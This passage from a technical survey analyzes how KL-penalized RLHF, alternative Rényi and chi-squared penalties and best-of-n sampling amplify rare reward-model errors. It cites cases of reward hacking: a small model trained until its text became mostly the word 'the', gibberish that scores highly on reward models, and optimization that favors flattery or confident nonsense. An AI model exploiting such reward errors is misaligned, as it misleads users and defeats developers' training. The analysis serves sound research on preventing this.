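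They also tested an artificial error by training Pythia 1B, a small language model, with PPO and a penalty that adjusted itself to hold the KL divergence near a target. The proxy reward was a reward model's score, which stood in for the true reward, plus a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but contained more "the"s than usual. Later it consisted largely of that word, and the proxy reward exceeded one billion.

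So training can find a heavy-tailed error when small steps lead toward it, as they do with a word count. The result was much more visible than in the theorem, where the model stays nearly unchanged. Kwa and colleagues say the result depends on the training settings and that clipping the reward would have prevented it.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's text were approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The test on Llama's text is more relevant because a base model writes text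 rather than random tokens.

They also used an optimization method to search for high-reward token sequences too rare to find by sampling. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's text, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise matched Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, but its average reward would be only 0.026 higher. If the reward were normally distributed, the same KL divergence could raise the average by more than five standard deviations.

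The sequence scores 2.57 above average, so by the tilt formula its probability under the tilted model is at most exp(2.57β − 1,340). This probability remains negligible until β is at least about 520, and probably far beyond that, because tilting also raises the probability of fluent responses with high scores.

Newer searches find far higher scores. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked a leading reward model that gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.5 and random tokens −3.4. Two versions of their attack found gibberish that averaged 33.6 and 43.8. These scores alone don't establish a heavy tail, because the tilt also depends on how improbable the gibberish is under the base model. But they show that a sample of ordinary responses can miss most of a reward model's range.

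Recent measurements on ordinary responses mostly agree with the earlier ones. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) finds that reward distributions across various prompts and models are often skewed, but that their upper tails closely follow a normal curve. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) also reports that it is reasonable to treat rewards as normally distributed.

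Tests for heavy tails are also easy to get wrong. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) estimated the tail index ξ of toxicity scores for text from four language models. A positive ξ indicates a power-law tail, and a negative ξ an upper limit. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to raise ξ by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

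The scale of the scores mattered even more. When Zhou used toxicity probabilities, ξ was between 0.9 and 1.2. Those values would normally indicate a very heavy tail, but a probability can't exceed 1, and the power-law fit was poor for three of the four models. With log-odds, the fits were good and ξ was between −0.18 and 0 for the top 1% of scores. A change of scale can turn a light tail into a heavy one, so a tail test has to use the same scale as the reward in training.

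A ξ near zero also doesn't prove that a tail is light in the sense that matters here, because the lognormal distribution has ξ = 0 but a critical tilt strength of zero. A better check is to compare the scores directly with an exponential distribution, as did Kwa and colleagues, who found that Starling's scores on Llama's text fell off faster than an exponential over the range they could observe.

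These measurements make heavy tails look unlikely for ordinary responses scored by current reward models. They don't cover rewards such as trading profits, which are known to have heavy tails. Scores from a judge that rates responses between 0 and 1 can't have a heavy tail, but that range only limits the amplification factor to e^β, about 485 million at β = 20.

### Rényi and chi-squared penalties

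KL divergence permits catastrophic Goodhart because it charges only for the logarithm of a probability ratio. Rényi divergence charges more for large ratios. For an order α above 1 it is

D_α(π ‖ π0) = 1/(α − 1) × log Σ π0(y) (π(y)/π0(y))^α

As α approaches 1, this divergence becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the variance of the probability ratio under the base model. The next table gives these divergences for the power-law example. In each row, the average reward rises by about 10.

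| Threshold t | KL (nats) | Rényi, order 2 (nats) | Rényi, order 3 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 3.25 | 4.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.038 | 3.26 | 5.87 |
| 10,000 | 0.0049 | 3.26 | 7.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00007 | 3.26 | 9.32 |

Getting the same gain from rarer and more extreme responses takes less KL divergence, no less divergence of order 2, and more divergence of order 3.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* derives the model with the highest average reward for a given Rényi budget. Unless the budget is large enough to put all the probability on the highest-scoring responses, the solution is

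π(y) proportional to π0(y) × max(r(y) − c, 0)^(1/(α−1))

The cutoff c depends on the budget. Responses that score below it get zero probability, and the weights of the rest grow as a power of the reward instead of exponentially. At order 2 the weight is r − c, and at order 3 it is the square root of r − c. With a cutoff of 0 and order 2, a reward of 10,000 gets 10,000 times the weight of a reward of 1, compared with 485 million times in the KL tilt at β = 0.002.

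The difference also matters for small rewards. In the earlier example, a vague answer, a helpful answer and confident nonsense have rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The table compares the order-2 solution, using a cutoff of 0, to the KL tilt for this example. Both have a KL divergence of 2.3 nats.

| | Base model | KL tilt (β = 2.36) | Order-2 solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague answer | 90% | 29% | 0% |
| Helpful answer | 9.9% | 33% | 97% |
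| Confident nonsense | 0.1% | 38% | 3% |
| Average proxy reward | 0.10 | 1.47 | 1.06 |

The KL tilt gives the helpful answer a probability of at most 36% for any β. The order-2 solution does much better because helpful answers start out 99 times as common as nonsense, and a linear weight multiplies the probability of nonsense by a factor only three times as large. It would help much less if the good answer were as rare as the bad ones. It also fails under stronger optimization, since the cutoff rises toward 1 as the budget grows, and nonsense reaches 50% at an order-2 divergence of 5.5 nats.

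An order-2 budget guarantees a finite reward gain whenever the reward has a finite variance. The gain is the covariance, under the base model, between the reward and the probability ratio, so it is at most σ√χ², where σ is the reward's standard deviation. The power-law reward above has an infinite variance, so order 2 is not quite enough. Spreading the probability over many thresholds could still raise the average reward without limit, though very slowly. For a tail of 1/t^a with a above 1, the order has to exceed a/(a − 1) to guarantee a finite gain.

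The paper proves a finite bound on the gain in reward for every Rényi order above 1 if the probability of a reward larger than x is at most 2 exp(−(x/K)^θ), for some scale K and exponent θ. This condition includes heavy tails with θ below 1 but not power laws. The bound grows like the Rényi budget to the power 1/θ. Its constants are so loose that, for θ = 0.5 and order 2, it allows a gain of more than 300 times the reward's scale even when the model has not changed. The bound therefore shows that the gain is finite but gives no useful estimate of its size.

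A pure chi-squared penalty can give responses zero probability, which breaks the derivation that methods such as DPO rely on. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) solves this by adding a KL penalty to the chi-squared penalty. If w is a response's probability ratio, the solution satisfies w + log w = β(r − c) for some constant c. As a result, w grows almost linearly with the reward when the reward is high, and shrinks exponentially without reaching zero when the reward is low. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty in 2026.

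### Experiments with the alternative penalties

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds* also compares the penalties in GRPO training. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model against a 0.5-billion-parameter proxy and used a stronger reward model as the gold reward. The proxy's scores were close to normal, so the researchers made their tails heavy by raising the size of each score to the power κ and keeping its sign, which doesn't change the order of the responses. With κ = 8, a score of 3 becomes 6,561, 2 becomes 256, and 0.5 becomes 0.004.

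With the KL penalty and κ of 6, 8 or 10, the gold reward rose and then collapsed while the proxy reward kept rising. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the gold reward rose and leveled off, and the proxy and gold rewards rose together throughout the observed range.

Every run used a penalty coefficient of 1, but the same coefficient is a stronger penalty at higher orders because Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises. Some of the stability may therefore come from holding the model closer to its starting point, and a KL penalty with a larger coefficient might have achieved the same. Standard GRPO also rescales the rewards within each group of responses. With four responses per prompt, as in this experiment, no rescaled reward can be more than about 1.7 standard deviations from the group's mean. The training therefore doesn't reproduce the mechanism in the theorem, where the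 result depends on the size of the reward.

As a check, the researchers made the tails heavy in a different way, by adding random noise to the rewards. Training was again stable at orders 2 to 10. But they didn't do a KL run with this noise, so the check can't show that the Rényi penalties helped.

In another experiment, the extreme scores came from a real weakness in a reward model. The researchers trained a model to attack the reward model with scrambled text, like the gibberish described above. With the KL penalty, the attacked model's scores had a heavier upper tail, and a second reward model's scores rose and then fell. With the stronger penalties, of orders 2 and 4, both models' scores rose and leveled off. These penalties limited extreme scores and kept the two reward models in closer agreement. The second model was scoring the same scrambled text, so its rising scores don't mean the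 responses improved.

There is also some evidence from ordinary reward models. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) drew up to 1,024 responses per prompt and chose among them with either exponential weights, as in the KL tilt, or linear weights, as in the chi-squared solution. On math and multiple-choice questions, accuracy under exponential weights rose with the number of responses and then often fell. Under linear weights, accuracy didn't fall, but it stopped improving early. A method that chose between the two weightings for each prompt reached a higher peak accuracy than linear weights, without the later fall seen with exponential weights.

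That method relies on an estimate of the reward's tail for each prompt, and the estimates varied widely across 500 prompts. But Hsu and colleagues use "heavy tail" differently, to mean that many responses score close to the reward's fixed maximum. The variation they found is a reason to adjust the penalty for each prompt, but it isn't evidence of the rare, enormous rewards that cause catastrophic Goodhart.

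## Long responses: large deviations of the total reward

Catastrophic Goodhart requires the probability of very high rewards to fall more slowly than any exponential. If the reward is instead a sum of many small contributions, one from each token, the probability of a very high total falls exponentially with the length of the response. Large deviation theory gives the exponent, which is the KL divergence needed to make that total typical.

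In the simplest case, a response has m tokens, the model draws each one independently from the same distribution, and each token x adds r(x) to the total reward. Let Z₁(β) be the average of exp(β r(x)) for a single token. The normalizer for the whole response is then Z₁(β)ᵐ.

### Cramér's theorem

Cramér's theorem gives the probability that the average reward per token reaches an unusually high value s:

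P(average reward ≥ s) ≈ exp(−m I(s)), with I(s) = max over β of [β s − log Z₁(β)]

The function I is called the rate function, and the maximization that defines it is the Legendre transform of log Z₁. The sign ≈ means only that the logarithm of the probability, divided by m, approaches −I(s) as m grows. A quantity whose probabilities decay in this way satisfies a large deviation principle.

The first half of the proof gives an upper bound on the base model's probability that the total reward R is at least ms. For any positive β, exp(β(R − ms)) is at least 1 whenever R is at least ms. The probability is therefore at most the base-model average of this exponential, which is exp(−m(β s − log Z₁)). The β that maximizes β s − log Z₁ gives the best bound, and setting the derivative to zero shows that the tilted model with this β has an average reward of exactly s.

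The other half shows that the bound is nearly reached. Under that tilted model, nearly all long responses have totals close to ms. Each of these responses has a base probability of about exp(−m I(s)) times its tilted probability. Their tilted probabilities add up to nearly one, so their base probabilities add up to about exp(−m I(s)).

At the maximizing β, I(s) is also the KL divergence per token of the tilted model from the base model. So if it takes D nats of total KL divergence to make an average reward typical, the base model produces that average reward with probability roughly e^(−D).

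### The base model's most likely route to a high reward

Suppose someone samples the base model until a response has a total reward of ms. Tilting doesn't change the relative probabilities of responses with this total, and the tilted model almost always produces totals close to ms. Its ordinary responses therefore look like the base model's rare high-reward responses. In *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics*, Burenev, Cloete and colleagues (2025) state that a long independent sequence, selected for an unusual average, behaves approximately like independent draws from the tilted distribution.

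Many mixtures of tokens can produce the same average reward. By Sanov's theorem, the base model generates a given mixture with probability about exp(−m × KL), where KL is the mixture's KL divergence from the base distribution. Among mixtures with average reward s, the tilted one has the smallest divergence, so every other mixture is exponentially less likely. According to Burenev and colleagues, Boltzmann did the same calculation for gas particles 80 years before Sanov.

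Tilting therefore makes a chosen rare event typical, along with whatever usually accompanies high reward in the base model's samples. If the base model most often reaches a high proxy reward through reward errors, the tilted model will too.

### A language with three tokens

Yang and colleagues illustrate the tilt with a vocabulary of three tokens. Each token's reward is the logarithm of its probability under a second distribution, (2/3, 1/9, 2/9), and the KL budget is 0.11 nats per token. Solving for the tilt strength gives β = 0.71.

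| Token | Reward | Base model | Tilted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.41 | 20% | 38.9% |
| 2 | −2.20 | 30% | 16.4% |
| 3 | −1.50 | 50% | 44.7% |

No token's probability doubles, but these small changes multiply across the many tokens of a long response. The next table shows how often token 1 makes up more than 35% of a response.

| Length | Total KL (nats) | Base model | Tilted model | Amplification factor |
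|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.2 | 3.2% | 55% | 17 |
| 100 | 11 | 1 in 6,800 | 76% | 5,200 |
| 200 | 22 | 1 in 4 million | 86% | 3.5 million |
| 1,000 | 110 | 8 × 10⁻²⁹ | 99.4% | 10²⁸ |

A share of tokens is also an average, so Cramér's theorem applies to it too. Its rate function is the two-outcome divergence d(q, p) from the discussion of KL budgets. Since d(0.35, 0.2) is 0.061, the estimated probability for 200 tokens is exp(−200 × 0.061), or about 5 in a million. The exact probability is 20 times smaller, because the theorem leaves out factors that change slowly with m. Cramér also derived an expansion that includes them.

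The average reward rises from −1.49 to −1.19 per token. With the correction, a 200-token response from the base model reaches this higher average with a probability of about 2 in 100 billion. A response of the same length from the tilted model reaches it about half the time.

Yang and colleagues also prove a large deviation principle for the reward of the tilted model. The probability that its average reward is near some other value s falls as exp(−m J(s)). Tilting further, or back toward the base model, until the average is s gives a new distribution, and J(s) is the KL divergence per token of that distribution from the current tilted model. For the base model's average of −1.49, J is 0.104, which gives an exponent of −20.9 for 200 tokens. The tilted model is therefore almost as unlikely to produce a response with the base model's average reward as the base model is to produce one with the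 tilted model's average.

### What a longer response changes

These numbers assume that the KL divergence grows in proportion to length, as it does when β stays fixed and every token adds its own reward. A developer could instead fix the total KL divergence at 22 nats. A response of 2,000 tokens then has only 0.011 nats per token, and the share of token 1 rises from 20% to 25.5%. In 2,000 base-model tokens, a share that high has a probability of roughly one in a billion. Averages over longer responses fluctuate less, so a smaller shift is just as improbable as a larger one in a shorter response.

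Real models' responses also vary in length, so adding a constant to every token's reward makes longer responses more or less likely, depending on the constant's sign. It would have no effect if all responses had the same length. Suppose the three-token model stops with probability 0.5% after each token, so that its responses average 200 tokens. All three rewards are negative, and at β = 0.71 each token multiplies a response's weight by an average of 0.39, so the tilted model's responses average only 1.6 tokens.

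Adding 2.20 to every token's reward, which raises the lowest reward to zero, has the opposite effect. Each extra token multiplies the weight by an average of 1.83, which more than offsets the chance of stopping. The total weight grows without limit as longer responses are included, so no tilted model exists unless response length is capped. The same divergence occurs when the tilt strength of an exponential reward reaches its critical value, because the base model's response lengths also have an exponential tail.

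### Sequences with memory

Real tokens depend on the text before them. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the theory to Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. A state can include several recent tokens, so the extension covers any model with a fixed, limited context. The total reward must be a sum of terms that each depend on two adjacent states.

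If P(a, b) is the base probability of moving from state a to state b, and r(a, b) is the reward for that move, then the tilted model moves from a to b with probability

P(a, b) × exp(β r(a, b)) × h(b) / h(a)

The function h(b) is the base-model average of exp(β × total remaining reward) for a response that has reached b, and h(a) is the same average one step earlier. The tilt therefore favors a token both for its immediate reward and for the later rewards it makes likely. One can calculate h backward from the end of the response, where no reward remains and h is 1.

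A two-state example shows how much this matters. A model begins a run of flattery after 1% of ordinary tokens and continues it after 90% of flattering tokens, so flattery makes up 9% of its tokens. Each flattering token earns a reward of 0.18, which at β = 1 multiplies the weight of a response by 1.2. The table shows how often the tilted model begins a run after an ordinary token.

| Position in the response | Chance of starting to flatter |
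|---|---|
| Last token | 1.2% |
| Ten tokens before the end | 3.7% |
| Far from the end | 9.3% |

At the last token, only the immediate reward counts, so the probability of starting a run of flattery barely changes. At earlier tokens, starting a run can lead to more rewarded tokens, and the model starts one up to nine times as often as before optimization. It also continues a run 98.9% of the time, so flattery makes up 90% of its tokens far from the end of the response. If optimization had counted only the immediate reward at each step, this share would have been 12%.

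Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that the tilted probabilities approach this steady state far from the end of a long response. There, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries P(a, b) exp(β r(a, b)) replaces Z₁. The eigenvalue's logarithm is 0.088 in the example, and the derivative of that logarithm with respect to β is the average reward per token.

They also prove a large deviation principle for the base model's average reward. The rate function at s is the smallest KL divergence per token from the base model of any stationary Markov chain whose average reward is s, so the tilted chain again describes the most likely way for the base model to reach that average. Both papers use their results to show that the KL divergence per token between best-of-n and the tilted model goes to zero as responses get longer.

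The extension has limited generality. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a context of 100 tokens, the chain has about 10⁴⁷⁰ states. The theorems describe responses much longer than the time it takes for the starting state to stop affecting the chain, and in a model that conditions on its whole response, that effect may never disappear. The theorems also require that every state can eventually lead to every other, which rules out a token that ends the response.

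### When the reward judges the whole response

The additive reward is an even stronger assumption, because most real rewards score only the finished response. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call Yang and colleagues' original assumptions strict, and Yang and colleagues concede that these assumptions may not reflect complex real-world cases.

Much of the theory holds for any reward. Among responses with the same score, the tilted model keeps the base model's relative probabilities. The look-ahead rule also holds. Let h of an unfinished response be the base-model average of exp(β × final reward) over all its completions. The tilted probability of the next token is its base probability times h after the token, divided by h before it.

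What fails is the steady growth with length. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) proves an identity for any bounded reward on a whole response:

KL divergence at β = ∫ t × (variance of the reward at tilt strength t) dt

with the integral running from 0 to β. In the memoryless model, the variance of the total reward is proportional to m, so the KL divergence is too. But a score with a range of R has a variance of at most R²/4, so the divergence can't exceed β²R²/8, however long the response is. For scores between 0 and 1 at β = 5, that is 3.1 nats for ten tokens or ten thousand.

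Suppose a 500-token solution to a math problem earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and the base model is right 1% of the time. At β = 5, the tilted model is right 60% of the time, an amplification factor of 60, and the KL divergence is 2.1 nats. These numbers would be the same for a 5,000-token solution with the same base accuracy, so the amplification factor has no exponent proportional to length.

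The change can also be spread unevenly over the tokens. Suppose the model can succeed only if it picks a certain method at one early token. It picks that method 5% of the time and then succeeds in 20% of cases. The look-ahead rule raises the probability of that token from 5% to 62%, and this choice accounts for 1.2 of the 2.1 nats. Where the choice of next token does not affect the chance of success, the rule leaves the token probabilities unchanged.

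A low average KL divergence per token is weak evidence that rare outputs have stayed rare. A total KL divergence of five nats can raise the probability of a set of outputs from one in a million to 41%, but over a 500-token response it averages only 0.01 nats per token.

### A single token that changes every later reward

Even when rewards add up over tokens, one choice can affect every token's reward. For example, Burenev and colleagues add a single random term, equally likely to be +1 or −1, to the average of m standard normal variables. The true rate function then has minima at −1 and +1, with a hump between them. The Legendre transform of log Z is always convex, so it misses the hump.

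In a response of 200 tokens, this term raises or lowers the total reward by 200. A tilt strength of just 0.01 makes the positive branch e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the negative one. The claim that tilting can make any chosen average typical therefore fails here. As β changes, the tilted model jumps from one branch to the other, so no value of β makes an average reward near 0 typical.

A rare branch behaves in the same way. If one response in a million starts with a phrase that adds 0.1 to the reward of each of 200 later tokens, the two-group formula applies with a margin of 20. If the rest of the reward has the same distribution with or without the phrase, the phrase reaches a probability of one half at β = 0.69, or at β = 0.069 with 2,000 later tokens. In this case, a longer response makes a rare output easier to amplify because the reward for a single choice accumulates with length.

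### Where trained models change

Language models do have such decisive tokens. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) calls them forking tokens, meaning tokens that would lead to a very different outcome if replaced. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three examples from grade-school math problems. In one, a small Llama model wrote "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, and left the birthday host out of its count. When the researchers weakened the model's preference for common tokens, the most likely token after "friends" became "invited", and the model went on to reach the right answer. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common forking tokens are.

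*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, measured where in a response reinforcement learning changes a model's next-token probabilities. The researchers compared the original Qwen2.5-32B with trained versions at every position in the trained models' solutions to competition math problems. The probabilities were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions with a training method called DAPO, and at more than 98% with a more conservative version of GRPO. The largest average changes came near the start of a response, with a smaller rise near the end.

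Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's token choices into the original model's solutions gradually recovered the gains from training. Inserting a similarly small number of the original model's choices into the trained model's solutions brought performance back down to the original level.

This pattern contradicts the memoryless model, in which every position changes by the same amount. It fits the look-ahead rule, which changes only the tokens that affect the expected outcome. The pattern doesn't confirm that training reaches the tilted model, because DAPO uses no KL penalty and so has no finite β to compare with. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given solutions, changed far more positions, so not all fine-tuning produces such sparse changes.

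## Best-of-n sampling compared with tilting at equal KL divergence

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) note in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that best-of-n sampling often beats models trained with reinforcement learning on plots of quality against KL divergence. But these plots show averages, and best-of-n and the tilt can change the probabilities of rare outputs by very different amounts at the same KL divergence.

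### The best-of-n distribution

Suppose that all responses have different rewards and that each one is individually very unlikely. Let u be a response's reward quantile, the share of base-model responses that score below it. Best-of-n returns a response y when one of the n draws is y and the other n − 1 draws all score lower. Any of the n draws could be the one that produces y, so

π_n(y) = π0(y) × n × u^(n−1)

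At n = 64, a response at the 99th percentile becomes 34 times as likely as before, and one at the 90th percentile becomes about one-twelfth as likely.

Best-of-n is a tilt with reward log u, tilt strength n − 1, and normalizer 1/n, because u^(n−1) equals exp((n − 1) log u). *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) also describes it as a tilt. Since log u can't exceed zero, no response becomes more than n times as likely.

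The same limit holds for any set of outputs E, with or without ties. Best-of-n can't return an output from E unless at least one of the n draws is in E, so

new probability of E ≤ 1 − (1 − π0(E))ⁿ ≤ n × π0(E)

With n = 64, a one-in-a-million set reaches at most one in 15,600, however badly the reward overrates it.

Rarity protects against best-of-n much more than against an increase in β. Suppose bad outputs start with probability ε in the two-group model, where every bad output outscores every good one. Their probability under best-of-n reaches one half when n is about 0.69/ε, which is 693 draws if ε is one in a thousand and 693,000 if it is one in a million. The same thousandfold drop in ε only doubles the β required for tilting to reach one half.

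The limit applies to a single round of selection. Beirami and colleagues mention that the developers of Llama 2 fine-tuned their model on best-of-n outputs. If a model learned the best-of-n distribution perfectly and the developer repeated the process, the factors would multiply, so three rounds of best-of-64 would be equivalent to best-of-262,144.

### Only the ranking matters

The table compares best-of-64 with a tilt that has the same KL divergence (2.35 nats), using the three-response example with rewards of 0, 1 and 3.

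| Response | Base model | Best-of-64 | Tilt (β = 2.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague answer | 90% | 0.1% | 28% |
| Helpful answer | 9.9% | 93.7% | 33% |
| Confident nonsense | 0.1% | 6.2% | 38% |
| Average proxy reward | 0.10 | 1.12 | 1.48 |

At equal KL divergence, tilting necessarily gets a higher proxy reward than best-of-n sampling, but it does so by producing six times as much nonsense.

Best-of-n doesn't always do better than tilting on rare errors. Best-of-64 would return the nonsense 6.2% of the time whether it scored 1.01, barely above the helpful answer, or 100. The tilt at the same β would produce it only 0.6% of the time at a score of 1.01, but almost always at a score of 100. An error has its full effect on best-of-n once it moves a bad output to the top of the ranking, and making the error larger changes nothing.

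The two methods can differ at equal KL divergence only if there are at least three different scores. With two scores, as in the two-group model, best-of-n at any n gives exactly the same distribution as tilting at some β.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n

If all rewards are different and no response is likely, the KL divergence of best-of-n depends only on n. It is the average of log(n u^(n−1)) over the responses that best-of-n returns. Their quantiles have density n u^(n−1), under which the average of log u is −1/n. The divergence is therefore

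KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs with rewards 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 2^(−n), so its KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

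The formula can't be too low. Each draw can be treated as a uniform random number between 0 and 1, where each response has an interval whose length equals its base probability and the intervals are arranged in order of increasing reward. Best-of-n then returns the response whose interval contains the largest of n numbers. The formula is the exact KL divergence between the distribution of that largest number and the distribution of a single draw. Keeping only the response and not the number discards information, which cannot raise the divergence. The reduction is large when a few responses have long intervals, because many draws then repeat an earlier response.

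If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 64 and δ of one in a million, this bound is 0.008 nats. The formula is therefore accurate for long free-form text with distinct scores, but it can be much too high for short answers. In the three-response example, it gives 3.17 nats instead of 2.35.

Tied rewards can make the formula wrong even if every response is unlikely. Suppose the reward depends only on whether a solution is right, and the base model is right 1% of the time. Best-of-64 is then right 47% of the time, at a KL divergence of 1.5 nats, while the formula gives 3.17. A comparison based on the formula would overstate the KL divergence best-of-n needs to reach this accuracy by more than a factor of two.

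Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate of the KL divergence that uses the base probability ε of the response that best-of-n returns. The estimate is close to the formula when nε is small. When nε is large, it is close to log(1/ε), the divergence needed to move all the probability onto that response. They conjecture that the estimate's average is never below the true divergence. They have not proved this, but tens of thousands of random numerical tests support it.

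They also show that the best-of-n response beats a base-model response on reward at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 98.46% for n = 64. The highest win rate that any model can reach at a KL divergence of 3.17 nats differs from this only in the sixth decimal place. This helps explain why best-of-n looks so good on plots of win rate against KL divergence.

### When best-of-n matches the tilt

Yang and colleagues prove that best-of-n and tilting become similar for long responses, under the previous section's assumptions of independent tokens and additive rewards. If a response has m tokens and the KL budget is δ nats per token, the matching number of draws is n = exp(mδ). With this n, the KL divergence per token between best-of-n and the tilted model goes to zero as m grows.

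The argument has three steps:

1. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model is at most log n, so best-of-n stays within the budget.
2. The base model reaches the tilted model's average reward with a probability of about exp(−mδ). The best of exp(mδ) draws therefore has about the same average reward per token as the tilted model.
3. If a model stays within the budget and its reward is almost as high as the tilted model's, its distribution must be close too. Its KL divergence from the tilted model is at most β times the shortfall in reward.

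Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove the same result for Markov chains.

This regime is hard to reach in practice because it requires so many draws. In the three-token language, a 200-token response at 0.11 nats per token has a total KL divergence of 22 nats, and best-of-n sampling needs about 3.6 billion draws to match it.

The theorem also doesn't tightly constrain the probabilities of rare outputs, since these can differ greatly between two distributions even when the KL divergence per token is small. Yang and colleagues conjecture that unusual rewards follow the same large deviation principle under best-of-n as under the tilted model. This is false for high rewards, because best-of-n multiplies the probability of any response by at most n = exp(mδ), while the tilt multiplies it by a further factor of exp(mβd) if the response's average reward is d above the tilted model's. In the three-token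 language, with β = 0.71, this further factor is more than a million for a 200-token response whose average reward is 0.1 above the tilted model's.

In a small example from the same paper, a response has two tokens, and the highest-scoring token has a base probability of 20% at each position, so it fills both positions 4% of the time. Best-of-2 raises its probability at each position to 33.4%. If the positions were still independent, as they are under the tilt, it would fill both 11.2% of the time. The actual figure is 7.8%, because best-of-2 can at most double the original 4%.

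For responses of a single token, Balasundaram and Rameshwar also identify the only case in which the two distributions are exactly equal. The weights exp(β r) and u^(n−1) must be proportional, so log u must be a linear function of the reward:

share of base-model responses with reward below r = exp(β (r − b) / (n − 1)), for r up to b

The rewards then have a maximum b, and their distances below it follow an exponential distribution. With a finite vocabulary, the equality is only approximate. For 100 equally likely outputs with rewards of this form and n = 10, the KL divergence between the two methods' output distributions is about 0.000016 nats.

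Yang and colleagues found that best-of-n and tilting agreed surprisingly closely in numerical tests that didn't rely on long responses. With random distributions over more than 1,000 outputs, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the tilted model was at most 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. The choice of rewards may partly explain this. Each reward was the logarithm of a random probability, and the logarithm of a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1 has the distribution in the theorem. We would learn little from tests with such rewards about rewards with a different upper tail.

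### Equal KL divergence, different tails

Normally distributed rewards have no maximum, so they don't belong to this family. At n = 64, where both methods have a KL divergence of 3.17 nats from the original model, the tilt raises the average reward by 2.52 standard deviations and best-of-n raises it by 2.34. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the tilted model is only 0.44 nats, but the two methods increase the probability of very high rewards by very different factors.

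| Event under the base model | Base probability | Amplification, best-of-64 | Amplification, tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward above 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 34 | 31 |
| Above 3 | 0.13% | 61 | 234 |
| Above 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 64 | 2,200 |
| Above 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 64 | 23,000 |
| Above 6 | 1 in a billion | 64 | 250,000 |

A reward above five standard deviations has a probability of one in 55,000 under best-of-64 and one in 150 under the tilt. If such scores come mainly from serious errors, the tilted model makes these errors hundreds of times as often as best-of-64, although their average rewards are similar.

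Best-of-n increases the probability of responses with moderately high rewards, about 1.7 to 2.8 standard deviations above average, more than the tilt does. A response with a reward exactly 2.5 standard deviations above average becomes 43 times as likely under best-of-64 and 23 times as likely under the tilt. A reward error that puts bad outputs in this range therefore does more damage under best-of-n.

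The two methods also differ at low rewards. Best-of-64 returns a response with a below-average reward only if all 64 draws are below average, which has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. The tilted model produces such a response 0.6% of the time. Best-of-n is therefore much better at removing bad outputs that have low proxy rewards.

The best-of-n and tilted distributions move further apart as n grows. Their average rewards both grow roughly like √(2 log n), which *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives as an upper bound on the expected maximum of n standard normal variables. But the KL divergence between the distributions rises from 0.44 nats at n = 64 to 0.67 at n = 1,000 and about 1.0 at n = 1,000,000. It becomes small only relative to log n, which is all that the theorems for long responses require.

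### Heavy-tailed rewards

Best-of-n is well defined even when the reward is so heavy-tailed that no tilted model exists. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of any output by at most n, so if rewards are never negative, the average reward is at most n times the base model's average. This rules out the extreme form of catastrophic Goodhart, in which the proxy reward becomes arbitrarily high at almost no KL divergence. For a reward that exceeds t with probability 1/t², best-of-64 raises the average from 2 to 14.2 at a KL divergence of 3.17 nats. The model constructed earlier for this reward reached an average of 12 at 0.0049 nats.

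*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* proves a tighter limit for best-of-n, which raises the average reward by at most the order of (log n)^(1/θ), where θ is the tail exponent. This result assumes the same tail condition as the paper's bound for Rényi budgets, so it does not cover power-law tails.

The paper also gives the Rényi divergence of best-of-n. At n = 64, the divergence of order 2 is 3.47 nats, slightly above the KL divergence. For the tilt with normal rewards and the same KL divergence, it is 6.35 nats. As the order increases, the divergence of best-of-n approaches log 64, or 4.16 nats, while that of the tilt grows without limit.

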